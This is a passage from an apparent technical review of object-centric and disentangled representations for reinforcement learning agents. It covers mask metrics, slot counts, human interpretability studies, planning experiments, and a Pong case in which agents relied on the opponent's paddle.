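Labels alone don't prevent leakage. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which a network learns one latent for the handwritten digit 4 and another for the digit 5. The network trains with full labels, but only on images of those two digits. A linear classifier then uses the two latents to decide whether images of the other eight digits show an odd or even number. The latents should be useless for this, but with those from a concept bottleneck, the classifier was right about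 64% of the time. The researchers measured leakage as twice the gap between accuracy and 50%, which gives about 28%.

A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder trained with concept labels. Only its concept latents feed the classifier, while its other latents encode the remaining information used to reconstruct the image. It also rejects an image as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor or if the latents lie far from those of every training class. In the digit test, the full GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the images, and the researchers counted each rejection as a random guess. Its leakage was about 2%. Without the rejection step, leakage rose to about 30%, slightly more than the concept bottleneck's.

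In another test, the networks learned shape, size and rotation from drawings of simple shapes near the middle of the image. The researchers then moved the shapes around. A classifier should not have been able to predict their position from the three learned concepts, but leakage was 80% for the concept bottleneck and 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection. With rejection, leakage was close to zero because the network rejected almost every test image.

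The latents still leaked, but the rejection step kept the classifier from using them. Rejection works for a classifier that may decline to answer, but an agent has to act at every time step, so it would need a safe fallback for frames it rejects.

GlanceNets produced better-aligned latents than concept bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered three datasets with five amounts of labelling each. However, the researchers used the known generating factors as a stand-in for human concepts, which they listed as a drawback a year later.

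### What the scores for objects measure

To check whether each slot covers what a person would call a single thing, researchers usually compare a model's masks with reference masks from human annotators or from the program that rendered the scene.

FG-ARI, the foreground version of the adjusted Rand index, counts pairs of pixels. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that the model puts in the same slot, $B$ the share that belong to the same object, and $S$ the share for which both are true. If the two groupings were unrelated, $S$ would be about $AB$. For an image with many pixels, the score is approximately

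$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - AB}.$$

Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, point out that opposite errors can get the same score. In a scene with four objects of equal size, a model that merges two of them and a model that cuts three of them in half would both get an FG-ARI of 0.71.

To separate such cases, they add two scores. Precision is the share of pairs joined by the model that really belong together. Recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the model joined. After a correction for chance, the two models look quite different:

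| Error | FG-ARI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four objects merged | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Three of four objects cut in half | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

For $K$ reference masks $G_k$ and predicted masks $P_j$, the other common score, mean best overlap, is

$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j \frac{|G_k \cap P_j|}{|G_k \cup P_j|}.$$

An object split evenly between two masks scores 0.5, and so does each of two equal-sized objects that share one mask, so this score doesn't distinguish splitting from merging either. One predicted mask can also be the best match for several objects. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses one version of the score for individual objects and another for whole classes. A single mask over two cows can get a perfect score on the class version, so representations for an agent that has to follow two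 identical balls need to be evaluated with the version for individual objects.

FG-ARI can fail badly on photographs. *SPOT* (2023), which introduced one of the slot models already compared with dense features, shows this with a trivial method that puts every pixel of an image into one mask. This method scored 49.9 on Pascal VOC, while the best trained model in the comparison scored 24.8. FG-ARI ignores the background, so a single mask gets a perfect score on any photograph that contains only one object. Mean best overlap does penalise the single mask, which scored 19.1 compared with 48.3 for SPOT.

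Improving one score can also make another worse. When Tran and colleagues changed only Slot Attention's weighted mean, ARI on synthetic videos rose from 53.3 to 71.2 with the background included, but fell from 65.5 to 57.6 for the foreground alone. They prefer a model that does fairly well on every score to one that is best on just one.

### The number of slots

The units that a slot model finds depend partly on how many slots its developer chooses. Zimmermann and colleagues tested Slot Attention on CLEVR with 225 combinations of slot counts for training and inference. CLEVR scenes contain up to ten objects, so eleven slots are enough for the objects and the background.

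With too many slots in training, precision stayed nearly perfect but recall fell because the model split objects, sometimes into parts that a person would recognise, such as the sides of a cube. With too few slots, both scores fell because the model merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training didn't fix a bad choice. If the number in training was about right, adding slots afterwards did little harm. Two other slot models and four other datasets showed a similar dependence on the number of slots.

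A developer who doesn't know how many objects to expect can't rely on reconstruction quality to choose the number. Reconstruction quality correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with ARI, so choosing the model with the best reconstructions would favour splitting objects.

Changing the training task helped more. Models trained to predict how a scene looks from another viewpoint clearly split objects across slots only in extreme cases, such as when they had 48 slots where five would do. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the model gains nothing by describing an object's parts separately, because the parts always change viewpoint together. Boxes around the objects in the first frame of a video also helped, but people have to draw them by hand.

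The problem persists in newer models. SlotContrast's FG-ARI on the synthetic MOVi-C videos fell from 69.3 to 61.8 when it had 15 slots instead of 11. The method in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) scored 74.8 with 15 slots. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) merges slots during training if they attend to overlapping regions. Two slots that divide a cube cleanly between them don't overlap, so this rule would leave them separate. Other methods choose the number of slots for each image, but *QASA* finds that they often favour prominent objects over fine structures, so they might miss Pong's ball.

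### Arms, mazes, scores and shadows

All of these scores assume that a scene has one correct division into objects, but Zimmermann and colleagues agree with Greff and colleagues that the division depends on the task. For example, a tree is one object when the task is counting trees but many objects when the task is counting leaves. Zimmermann and colleagues would therefore like users to control a model's level of detail.

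Others think physics supplies a standard. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others found that infants divide the world into things that move as wholes. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to images by counting a group of pixels as one object if it moves as a unit when pushed. The paper's network, SpelkeNet, learns from internet videos to predict motion. Given a still image, the researchers pick a spot that looks movable, add an imaginary push there and let the network predict what else will move. They repeat this with different pushes and group the points that tend to move together.

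They tested the method on images whose objects they had checked by hand against this definition, and it did better than SAM, which had learned from labelled masks. SAM often outlines things that don't move separately, such as a logo on a bottle or a camera lens. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) finds the same fault in two widely used sets of reference masks, which include parts of objects and shapeless areas of background. A high score against such masks therefore shows agreement with the annotators' conventions, which may not suit an agent.

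A shadow doesn't count as an object under this standard. This works for a robot, which shouldn't try to pick up a shadow. But some video games draw a ball's shadow to show how high the ball is, and a policy for such a game needs the shadow as a separate entry.

A maze is excluded too, because it doesn't move. Venkatesh and colleagues removed streets, walls, fixed shelves, kitchen sinks and traffic signs from their test images for this reason. Like OCAtari's definition of an object, this rule can leave out things an agent needs, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man or road signs.

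A robot arm can be counted as one object or several, because its links move together when the base turns and separately when the elbow bends. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) therefore treats common motion as a matter of degree, estimating how often two points move together across many situations. Someone still has to choose a cutoff to turn these estimates into a list of objects, and the choice affects what a policy can express. For example, MPI3D, one of the datasets in the GlanceNets experiments, describes an entire arm by its horizontal and vertical position, but a rule to keep the elbow off the table would need the joint angles.

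Methods that discover factors through actions use controllability as their standard, which can pick out different units. An arm's joints are separate units if each has its own motor. Pong's score display might also count as a unit because the agent changes it by winning points, even though nobody can push it. The opponent's paddle counts as a unit under common motion because it moves as a whole, but not under controllability, because the agent doesn't control it.

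Common motion seems a good standard for things an agent should grasp or push. Neither standard covers everything a policy's rules may need to refer to, so the remaining cases depend on the task.

Training on a task can also change the units. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes varying the latents of a policy trained on demonstrations with a real robot arm. As one latent changed, the decoded image jumped from a cube on the table to a cube in the gripper, without showing any positions in between. The paper suggests this happened because the latents are discrete and because the intermediate positions matter less for imitating the demonstrations. People could call this unit "held", but a latent that is useful for a task won't always be so easy to name.

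### Tests with people

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested directly whether people can understand latents. Participants saw two images and had to make the first match the second. Each latent had its own control, mostly sliders, and moving a slider changed the first image immediately. Participants could skip an image after trying for 30 or 45 seconds.

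The tests used the small drawings of hearts, ovals and squares, curves made from a line and a wave, and handwritten digits. For the drawings and curves, the researchers also built a version whose sliders controlled the true factors. All models in the table have five latents, except that the one with digit labels has an additional control for choosing the digit. Each percentage is the average share of targets that 15 online participants matched:

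| Model | Drawings | Curves | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| β-TCVAE | not tested | not tested | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | not tested | not tested | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | not available |

These results support the link between disentanglement and human understanding. On the drawings, the first two models and the true factors had disentanglement scores of 0.14, 0.40 and 1.00, and their completion rates ranked in the same order. On the digits, penalising dependence between latents helped, and adding labels helped further.

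The scores don't capture everything that matters to people, though. The VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.40 on both the drawings and the curves, but participants rated its difficulty at 6.2 out of 7 on the drawings and 4.1 on the curves. In interviews, one participant quickly found separate sliders for the slope and height of the curves. Another was confused to find that two sliders moved the drawings diagonally. Marconato and colleagues give rotated coordinates as an example of a mixture that people can understand. The diagonal sliders were also nonlinear, so the participant's confusion doesn't refute that example, but it shows why such assumptions need testing.

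Ross and colleagues also asked ten students to think aloud and label the latents of the digit models. For the latent that determined the digit, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". For another latent of the same model, the labels included "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". One student said of some latents that "there's not an agreed upon word" for what they did. On average, only 20% of the students could label a given latent of the plain autoencoder. Nobody claimed to understand even the best model completely.

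The online results for the digits probably overstate how well the worst models did, because the researchers excluded participants who didn't match any target. For an autoencoder with ten latents, they kept only 42% of participants. Most of the students also complained that the measure of similarity between images didn't match what they saw.

A simpler test was misleading. Participants saw example curves with low, medium and high values of one latent, then classified a new curve. They were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors, although the autoencoder's latents were much harder to understand. Interviews suggest that people matched the pictures by eye without working out what the latent meant. This suggests that the similar rows of pictures researchers often present are weak evidence that a latent is interpretable.

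More recent studies with people have examined other kinds of learned features. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named concepts that image classifiers had learned without labels, matched images to them and picked out images that didn't belong. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three studies, with 21 to 23 people each, on features from vision-language models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people described two features extracted from a DINO network and predicted how strongly each would respond to parts of an image. The task took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, ten latents would take about two hours, and a single slot may have 64 numbers or more.

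No study appears to have tested in this way whether people understand slots. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) converts the contents of slots into discrete concepts that people can inspect and revise, but this does not show that people name the concepts correctly. The main evidence for slots is still the scores for their masks, which show which pixels a slot covers but not what its numbers mean. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) gives the example of a slot for an apple, which could stand for the fruit, the company or any round object.

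## Whether factored and object-based states improve policies

An agent may not act any better just because people can name every latent in its representation. Many researchers expected that representing factors and objects separately would help agents learn faster and cope with changed scenes. If they were right, developers could choose an interpretable state without giving up performance. Early experiments tested separate factors, and most recent ones test slots.

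### DARLA's unfamiliar rooms

In *DARLA*, Higgins and colleagues trained an agent in three stages:

1. Learning to see: a β-VAE learns an encoder from images alone, without any reward.
2. Learning to act: the encoder stays fixed while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on its latents.
3. Transfer: the agent acts in a changed environment without further training.

One test used DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment, where the agent gained a point for each can or balloon it picked up and lost a point for each hat or cake. Cans and hats appeared only in green rooms while the policy was learning, and then in pink rooms during the test. The encoder had already seen every object in both kinds of room, so these combinations were new only to the policy. In another test, a robot arm trained in simulation had to reach for an object under new colours and camera positions, and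 a real arm had to do the same task.

Higgins and colleagues replaced DARLA's encoder with each of two others trained on the same images. One was a β-VAE with a lower β, whose latents mixed objects with rooms. The other was a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted images. DARLA transferred better than either, with a reported median improvement of 2.7 times across tasks and learning algorithms.

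They also trained encoders with different values of β and compared their disentanglement with the agent's reward in the pink rooms. The correlation was 0.6, so disentanglement accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward in a straight-line fit. But β also changes how much information an encoder keeps. In the arm task, DARLA's encoder used only 8 of its 32 latents, whereas both comparison encoders used all 32. A policy with fewer active inputs has fewer irrelevant details to rely on, so compression may explain part of the benefit.

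Keeping the encoder fixed also helped transfer, at least for some algorithms. A3C agents transferred significantly worse on every task when the encoder could change while they learned to act. DQN agents transferred very well even with an adjustable encoder, and the researchers did not explain this difference.

### A robot finger and 11,520 policies

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They trained 240 encoders, half of them β-VAEs and half Ada-GVAEs, which learn from pairs of images. They then used these encoders to train 11,520 policies for a three-jointed robot finger that had to reach for a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or push it to a target. Each policy received the encoder's ten latents along with the finger's joint angles and speeds, so it mainly needed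 the image for the cube's position.

The researchers trained the encoders on simulated images with cubes in eight colours, and the policies on four of those colours. They then tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours the encoders had never seen, on a sphere and on a real robot.

The researchers trained a small network to predict the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the latents, using images with some of the colours, and then measured its errors on images with other colours. When an encoder's latents still allowed accurate predictions, policies trained with that encoder tended to keep working under the same kind of change. The link came mainly from the cube's position and rotation, which the policy could not get from its other inputs. Training a reaching policy took about 1,000 times as much computation as this prediction task, so a developer with a few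 labelled images could use the task to choose an encoder.

Disentanglement was a much worse predictor of reward. In the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with reward on colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not. None correlated with reward on colours that were new to both. Disentanglement itself may not explain the weak correlation, because disentangled encoders also tend to make the factors easier to predict.

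To check this, Träuble and colleagues took the reward earned by each encoder's policies and subtracted the average for the five encoders with the most similar accuracy in predicting the factors. For example, if an encoder's policies scored 0.90 and its five neighbours averaged 0.88, the remainder would be 0.02. These remainders no longer correlated with disentanglement, so more disentangled encoders had no advantage over others with similar prediction accuracy.

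An ordinary policy network may have no reason to take advantage of separate latents, so the researchers repeated all the training with a penalty on the weights of the policy's first layer, which encourages it to ignore latents it doesn't need. The penalty improved transfer in general, but they found no clear link with disentanglement. Adding noise to the images while training the encoder helped more reliably, both with colours new to the encoder and on the real robot.

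Träuble and colleagues chose 50 reaching policies whose encoders had done well on the prediction task with real images, and tested them on the real robot without any further training. About 80% of the policies brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube.

These results weaken DARLA's conclusion. Its correlation of 0.6 was not adjusted for how easily a policy can extract the important factors, so more disentangled encoders may have done better simply because they made the objects easier to identify. The robot study tested only variational autoencoders, and its scenes contained only one object, so it doesn't show that separation is useless in a scene where a policy has to ignore many things at once.

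### Sorting the state by control and reward

CausalDreamer tests a coarser separation, sorting the parts of the state into four groups by whether the agent controls them and whether they matter for reward. Jha and colleagues added these groups to a 350-million-parameter world model already trained on 200 tasks. They kept its image encoder fixed, trained small networks to divide the encoder's output into the four groups, and then trained the world model further to predict the groups.

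The agent plans by generating 256 sequences of actions, predicting their rewards over 32 steps and refining the best ones. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers used

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R$ is the agent's return. In a task where the agent catches a ball in a cup, random actions earn 9.3 and an expert earns 1,000. CausalDreamer earned 179.4, which gives a score of 0.172. The table shows average scores, with separate rows for the three kinds of change to familiar tasks:

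| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 changed versions | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| – new background (2) | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| – new object (1) | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| – new maze (3) | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

The gains appeared with new backgrounds and in a task where a banana replaced a cube. CausalDreamer did worse than the original model in all three new mazes, and in the new environments neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. CausalDreamer's groups come from the rewards of familiar tasks, which may be a poor guide to what matters in an unfamiliar game.

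On the familiar tasks, the researchers also tested a model with the same amount of extra training but no groups. It scored 0.167, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement there. They report no such comparison for the changed versions, where the gain was larger.

Jha and colleagues tested how well the groups were separated by changing only the background in two tasks. The two groups that should not matter for reward accounted for 74% to 79% of the resulting change in the state, compared with 44% to 46% for the corresponding parts of the original state. This fits the better scores with new backgrounds. However, the world model uses all four groups to predict rewards during planning, so changes in the irrelevant groups can still affect its choices. The researchers ran 20 episodes per task and did no significance tests. Even the best average in the table is less than halfway from random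 to expert play.

### Where slots help a policy

Yoon and colleagues designed games that show more clearly when representing objects separately helps. They compared slots with single vectors for the whole image and with grids of vectors for image regions. They pretrained some encoders on images and trained others together with the policy. They also trained agents on the true game state to see how well an agent could do with perfect information.

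When the agent had to reach a blue square and avoid other shapes, nearly every representation gave success rates above 80%. The exceptions were single vectors learned in advance, apparently because the policy could not extract the individual objects from them. A convolutional network trained together with the policy did well, so an agent does not need slots to find a target that always looks the same.

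When the agent had to push the square to a corner, only two image-based agents succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as often as an agent given the true state. One used slots from SLATE. The other used the convolutional network trained with the policy and learned faster. Agents using slots from Slot Attention or IODINE failed, so having slots was not enough. The researchers suspect that SLATE's more powerful decoder produces slots that better suit a transformer policy.

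Slots had a clear advantage when the agent had to find the odd one out, either an object without a duplicate or one with a unique colour or shape. The target changes from game to game, so the agent has to compare the objects. Agents with slots from SLATE or Slot Attention did nearly as well as agents with the true state. Agents that learned separate object vectors together with the policy succeeded only about half the time, perhaps because rare rewards gave them too little information to learn from. Agents with grids of region vectors failed, although they also used a transformer.

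The failure of region vectors may not extend to the pretrained features researchers use now. Yoon and colleagues' pretrained grid came from a masked autoencoder (MAE). In Li and colleagues' tests, this kind of network grouped patches much less reliably than DINOv2.

In a fifth task, which required no comparison between objects, a simulated robot finger had to touch a blue object before any others. SLATE sometimes divided objects between slots and did not capture the finger accurately. The agent using SLATE still learned faster and succeeded more often than agents with a convolutional network or a VAE, so slots can be useful even when they are imperfect.

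Yoon and colleagues also tested the agents on scenes that differed from those in training. Agents with slots generally coped when the number of objects changed. New colours had little effect when only the objects to avoid changed, but they caused large drops in the odd-one-out games, where success with the true state fell from almost 100% to 30% or less. Slots held up better in all but one condition of these games. The true state gave each type of object an arbitrary number, so a new type was represented by a number that had not appeared in training. A readable state can thus be complete and correct but encode objects in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

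### Planning with better slots

Slots can also serve as the state of a world model. To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then predicts where different sequences of actions would lead. It prefers sequences whose final predicted slots $\hat z_k$ are close to the goal's slots:

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_k - z_{k,\text{goal}} \rVert^2.$$

The distance between predicted and goal slots is only meaningful if the slots stay in the same order. Suppose each slot holds a single position and the predicted slots are 10 and 50. If the goal's slots are 50 and 10 because the encoder swapped the objects, the distance is (1,600 + 1,600)/2 = 1,600, even though the scene already matches the goal. An encoder that doesn't keep slots in order needs an extra step to match them.

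In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) asked whether finding objects more accurately leads to better planning. Their main test was PushT, in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. They took encoders from different stages of SlotContrast's training and built the same kind of world model on each. Planning success had a correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI, which measures how well the slots separate foreground objects. Once the slots were good, improving them further did little to increase planning success.

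All of these encoders came from the same method, and the ones with better masks had generally trained for longer, so their slots may also have described the objects better in ways that the mask score doesn't measure. The relation levelled off early in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The mask score in that task depends mostly on the large arm, even though the agent's success depends on the small cube.

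Earlier slot planners used extra help. Some received direct readings of the agent's own state, such as its position. Some also had to predict hidden slots from the visible ones during training, which should teach them how objects interact. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested both aids with SlotContrast and with VideoSAUR, an older method whose slots mix objects with the background. The table gives success rates on PushT, with one hidden slot where applicable:

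| Slots from | No aids | Own state | Hidden slot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7% | 85.3% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 85.3% |

With good slots, neither hiding a slot nor giving the agent's own state was necessary. With poor slots, doing both closed the gap, but hiding a slot without giving the state made performance worse. The researchers suspect that when the planner had the state readings, it relied on them and learned little about how objects interact. The ten-point difference between the two encoders may not be due to cleaner masks alone, because SlotContrast also keeps objects in the same slots over time and used newer DINOv3 features in this experiment.

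### Slots, dense features and changed scenes

The same study compared the slot planner with two planners that don't divide the scene into objects. DINO-WM predicts the dense features of a frozen DINOv2 network. LeWM represents the whole image as one vector and learns its encoder together with the world model. The researchers trained all three on PushT scenes with fixed colours, sizes and shapes, then changed one property at a time.

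The slot planner kept the highest success rates when objects changed colour. DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour hurt all three planners, LeWM most. In the cube task, the slot planner and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual performance under every change. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features probably account for much of this robustness, since both robust planners used them.

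This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because LeWM also differs from the other planners in using a single vector for the whole scene. A better test would include slots learned without pretrained features, or a single vector computed from pretrained features.

Every planner failed when the objects had new shapes. A square block turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed in the same place, so a world model that divides the scene into objects and recognises the new block correctly can still predict its motion wrongly.

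### Learning slots through prediction

Slots can support good planning in familiar scenes without pretrained features. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trains an encoder, its slots and a world model together from pixels. One part of the model predicts how each slot will change, and another combines the slots into a single scene vector and predicts how that vector will change.

If the encoder were trained only on prediction, it could give every image the same vector, which would make every prediction correct but the vectors useless. To prevent this, another training term pushes the scene vectors to spread out like samples from a normal distribution. A contrastive term trains each slot to select similar content in every image.

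The researchers compared success rates in four environments, including Two-Room, where an agent moves through a doorway, and Reacher, where an arm has to reach a given position. The scores for DINO-WM and LeWM come from earlier work that used the same evaluation settings.

| Planner | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
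| Slots trained to reconstruct images | 99.8 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| GOLeWM, planning with scene vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

The last two rows come close to isolating the effect of representing objects separately, because both planners use the same encoder. The planner that uses slots scored almost ten points higher on average, mostly because of the cube task. But the slots also contain more numbers than the scene vector (512 against 192 on PushT), and the two planners use different predictors.

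The training objective mattered about as much. Slots trained to reconstruct images did worse on average than DINO-WM's dense features. On PushT, removing the prediction of the scene vector lowered GOLeWM's success rate from 98.3% to 56.0%, and removing the term that spreads out the scene vectors lowered it to 1.3%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

Without the contrastive term, the masks overlapped more in an example image, but success was still 97.0%. This weakens the link between clean masks and good planning that Nazirjonov and colleagues found. A planner needs the positions of the pusher and the block, but how neatly the slots divide them may not matter much.

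The slots also held information about other objects. Donninelli and Panizon used linear probes to predict the block's position from individual slots. The correlation was 0.999 for the block's slot, 0.873 for the pusher's and 0.884 for the background's. The pusher's correlation could arise partly because the pusher is often near the block. The background's is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that a policy could learn about the block from a slot that seems to contain none of it.

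### How much comes from the rest of the agent

A slot planner may beat another planner for reasons that have little to do with slots. Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, tested a slot planner on four simulated robot tasks: pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking blocks and fitting a square part onto a peg. A policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations suggests the initial actions. The planner then improves them by calculating how small changes would affect the distance to the goal. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes:

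| Version | Button | Lever | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Without slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Imitation policy without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without imitation policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slots made almost no difference on the easier tasks but raised success by 22 and 18 points on the two harder ones, compared with the version without slots. With only 50 episodes, these differences are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 42% success rate on stacking runs from 29% to 56%. Slot-MPC had a very large advantage over DINO-WM, but that comparison is less fair because DINO-WM had to search for long sequences of actions without an imitation policy to start from. Without that policy, Slot-MPC also failed completely on the two harder tasks.

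Slots make planning much faster. Slot-MPC's four slots contain 512 numbers in total, whereas DINO-WM's features contain 75,264. On the button and lever tasks, Spieler and colleagues' planner took 0.42 seconds to choose an action, and DINO-WM took 144 seconds. When they replaced their planning method with one that samples many action sequences, as DINO-WM's does, choosing an action took 4.2 seconds. Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from the smaller state, though the sampling methods also differ.

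*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, which trains its policy inside a slot world model and learns the slots from scratch while it learns to act. On eight navigation and button-pressing tasks seen from the agent's point of view, STICA averaged 12.4 points, against 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent without slots. On three of Yoon and colleagues' tasks, it beat the other world-model agents by a large margin only in pushing, with 33% success against 16% for DreamerV3.

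In an ablation of STICA on two of the button tasks, adding an object-centric world model to an earlier agent gave only a marginal gain. Letting the policy and value networks process objects separately helped noticeably, and teaching them to give more weight to relevant objects helped substantially. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the policy used the slots.

In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) combine the same kind of weighting with a planner that explores a tree of possible actions. Across eight tasks, their agent had a higher average score early in training than other agents, both with and without slots. They used different slot encoders for different tasks, so a developer who needs one encoder for all tasks may see less benefit.

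### Absolute and relative positions

The way a state encodes positions can also affect how easily a policy is learned, even when the objects described are the same. For example, a list of objects may give each object's absolute position on the screen or its position relative to the player.

The Atari game Asterix shows how the two forms differ. The player moves between horizontal lanes, collecting useful objects and avoiding lyres. Suppose that the player is at (60, 80) and a lyre is at (90, 80). Subtracting the player's position from the lyre's gives

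$$(90, 80) - (60, 80) = (30, 0),$$

so the lyre is 30 pixels to the right in the same lane. Later, the player is at (100, 112) and another lyre is at (130, 112). All four coordinates have changed, but the difference is still (30, 0). A policy that receives the difference can respond in the same way as before. A policy that receives absolute positions has to learn from experience that the two situations are alike.

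The same holds wherever the pair appears. If the object is at $o$, the player is at $p$ and both move by $t$, then

$$(o + t) - (p + t) = o - p.$$

Relative positions therefore build in a regularity that the policy would otherwise have to learn. A neural network can learn to subtract the player's position from the other objects' positions, which is easy if it receives all the objects at once in a fixed order, as the Darmstadt group's policies did. A transformer starts with a separate vector for each object and has to bring the player's position into the other vectors before it can subtract, so it might benefit more from being given relative positions.

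Relative positions also don't show how close the player is to the edge of the screen, because the player's position relative to itself is always (0, 0). To get this information, the policy must also receive an absolute position or treat the edge as an object. Someone also has to choose the reference point. This is easy in Asterix but harder in table football, where a player controls several rows of figures and the most useful reference point may change as the ball moves.

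The subtraction is harder with slots because the result would mix differences in position with differences in colour and shape. A program could instead calculate each object's centre from its mask and subtract the centres, if the masks are accurate and the program can identify which slot contains the player.

### Which property made the difference

The evidence that separating factors improves policies is the weakest. DARLA's advantage may come partly from compression or from making the important factors easier to read from the representation. In the robot-finger study, performance depended on whether the cube's position could still be read from the representation when the scene changed. CausalDreamer's gains with new backgrounds are better evidence for separation, but they come from separating large groups of latents and did not extend to new environments.

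The evidence for separating objects is stronger, mainly in tasks where an agent has to compare objects or plan how one will move another. The clearest evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues' odd-one-out games. GOLeWM also planned better with slots than with a single vector from the same encoder, although much of its success depended on how it learned those slots. Pretraining is a likely reason both slots and dense features coped with new colours in PushT, but it did not help with new shapes.

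Absolute and relative positions describe the same objects and differ only in form, so choosing between them is a separate question. None of these experiments measured how much that choice affects an agent's score. However, a person can write a rule more easily using the distance from the player to a lyre than using their two absolute positions.

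## Whether people can read and correct the resulting policies

Even when the inputs are well chosen, a rule that an agent has learned can mislead a reader if any one of three conditions fails. Each input must represent what its name describes, and the rule that turns the inputs into an action must be short enough to follow. The agent must also have no other route from the image to the action, since the rule would not account for behaviour produced that way. Glanois and colleagues likewise argue that all of an agent's components should be intelligible.

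### Why clean slots are not enough

Suppose an agent has six slots of 64 numbers and each slot holds exactly one object. If its policy is a small network with 64 units in the first layer, that layer alone has 6 × 64 × 64 = 24,576 weights. A person may know that slot 3 holds the ball, but she doesn't know what the 12th number in that slot represents, and the network mixes it with 383 other numbers before choosing an action.

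The agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* models actions, rewards and future states at the level of slots, but its rule for choosing an action is still a neural network.

The Darmstadt group's SCoBots use named objects, explicit relations and a decision tree, so they can in principle meet all the conditions. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that they also omit the extra channel for unnamed information that some other concept-based agents have.

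### The opponent's paddle in Pong

When the Darmstadt researchers followed a SCoBot's decision tree for a frame of Pong, they found that the agent's choice of action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated.

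The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so the typical error in guessing the ball's height from the paddle's is $\sqrt{1 - 0.996^2}$, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle therefore earns almost the same reward as one that follows the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

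In Pong, both ordinary agents trained on pixels and SCoBots used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles for the pixel-trained agents. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they did not show how the agents used it, and the same maps would make sense if the agents were aiming the ball past the opponent.

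The researchers also built a version of Pong in which the opponent stops after returning the ball. In the Pong frame used earlier, the opponent is at a height of 50 and the ball will arrive at 72. If the opponent stays at 50, an agent that copies its position will miss, because a paddle is only 16 pixels tall.

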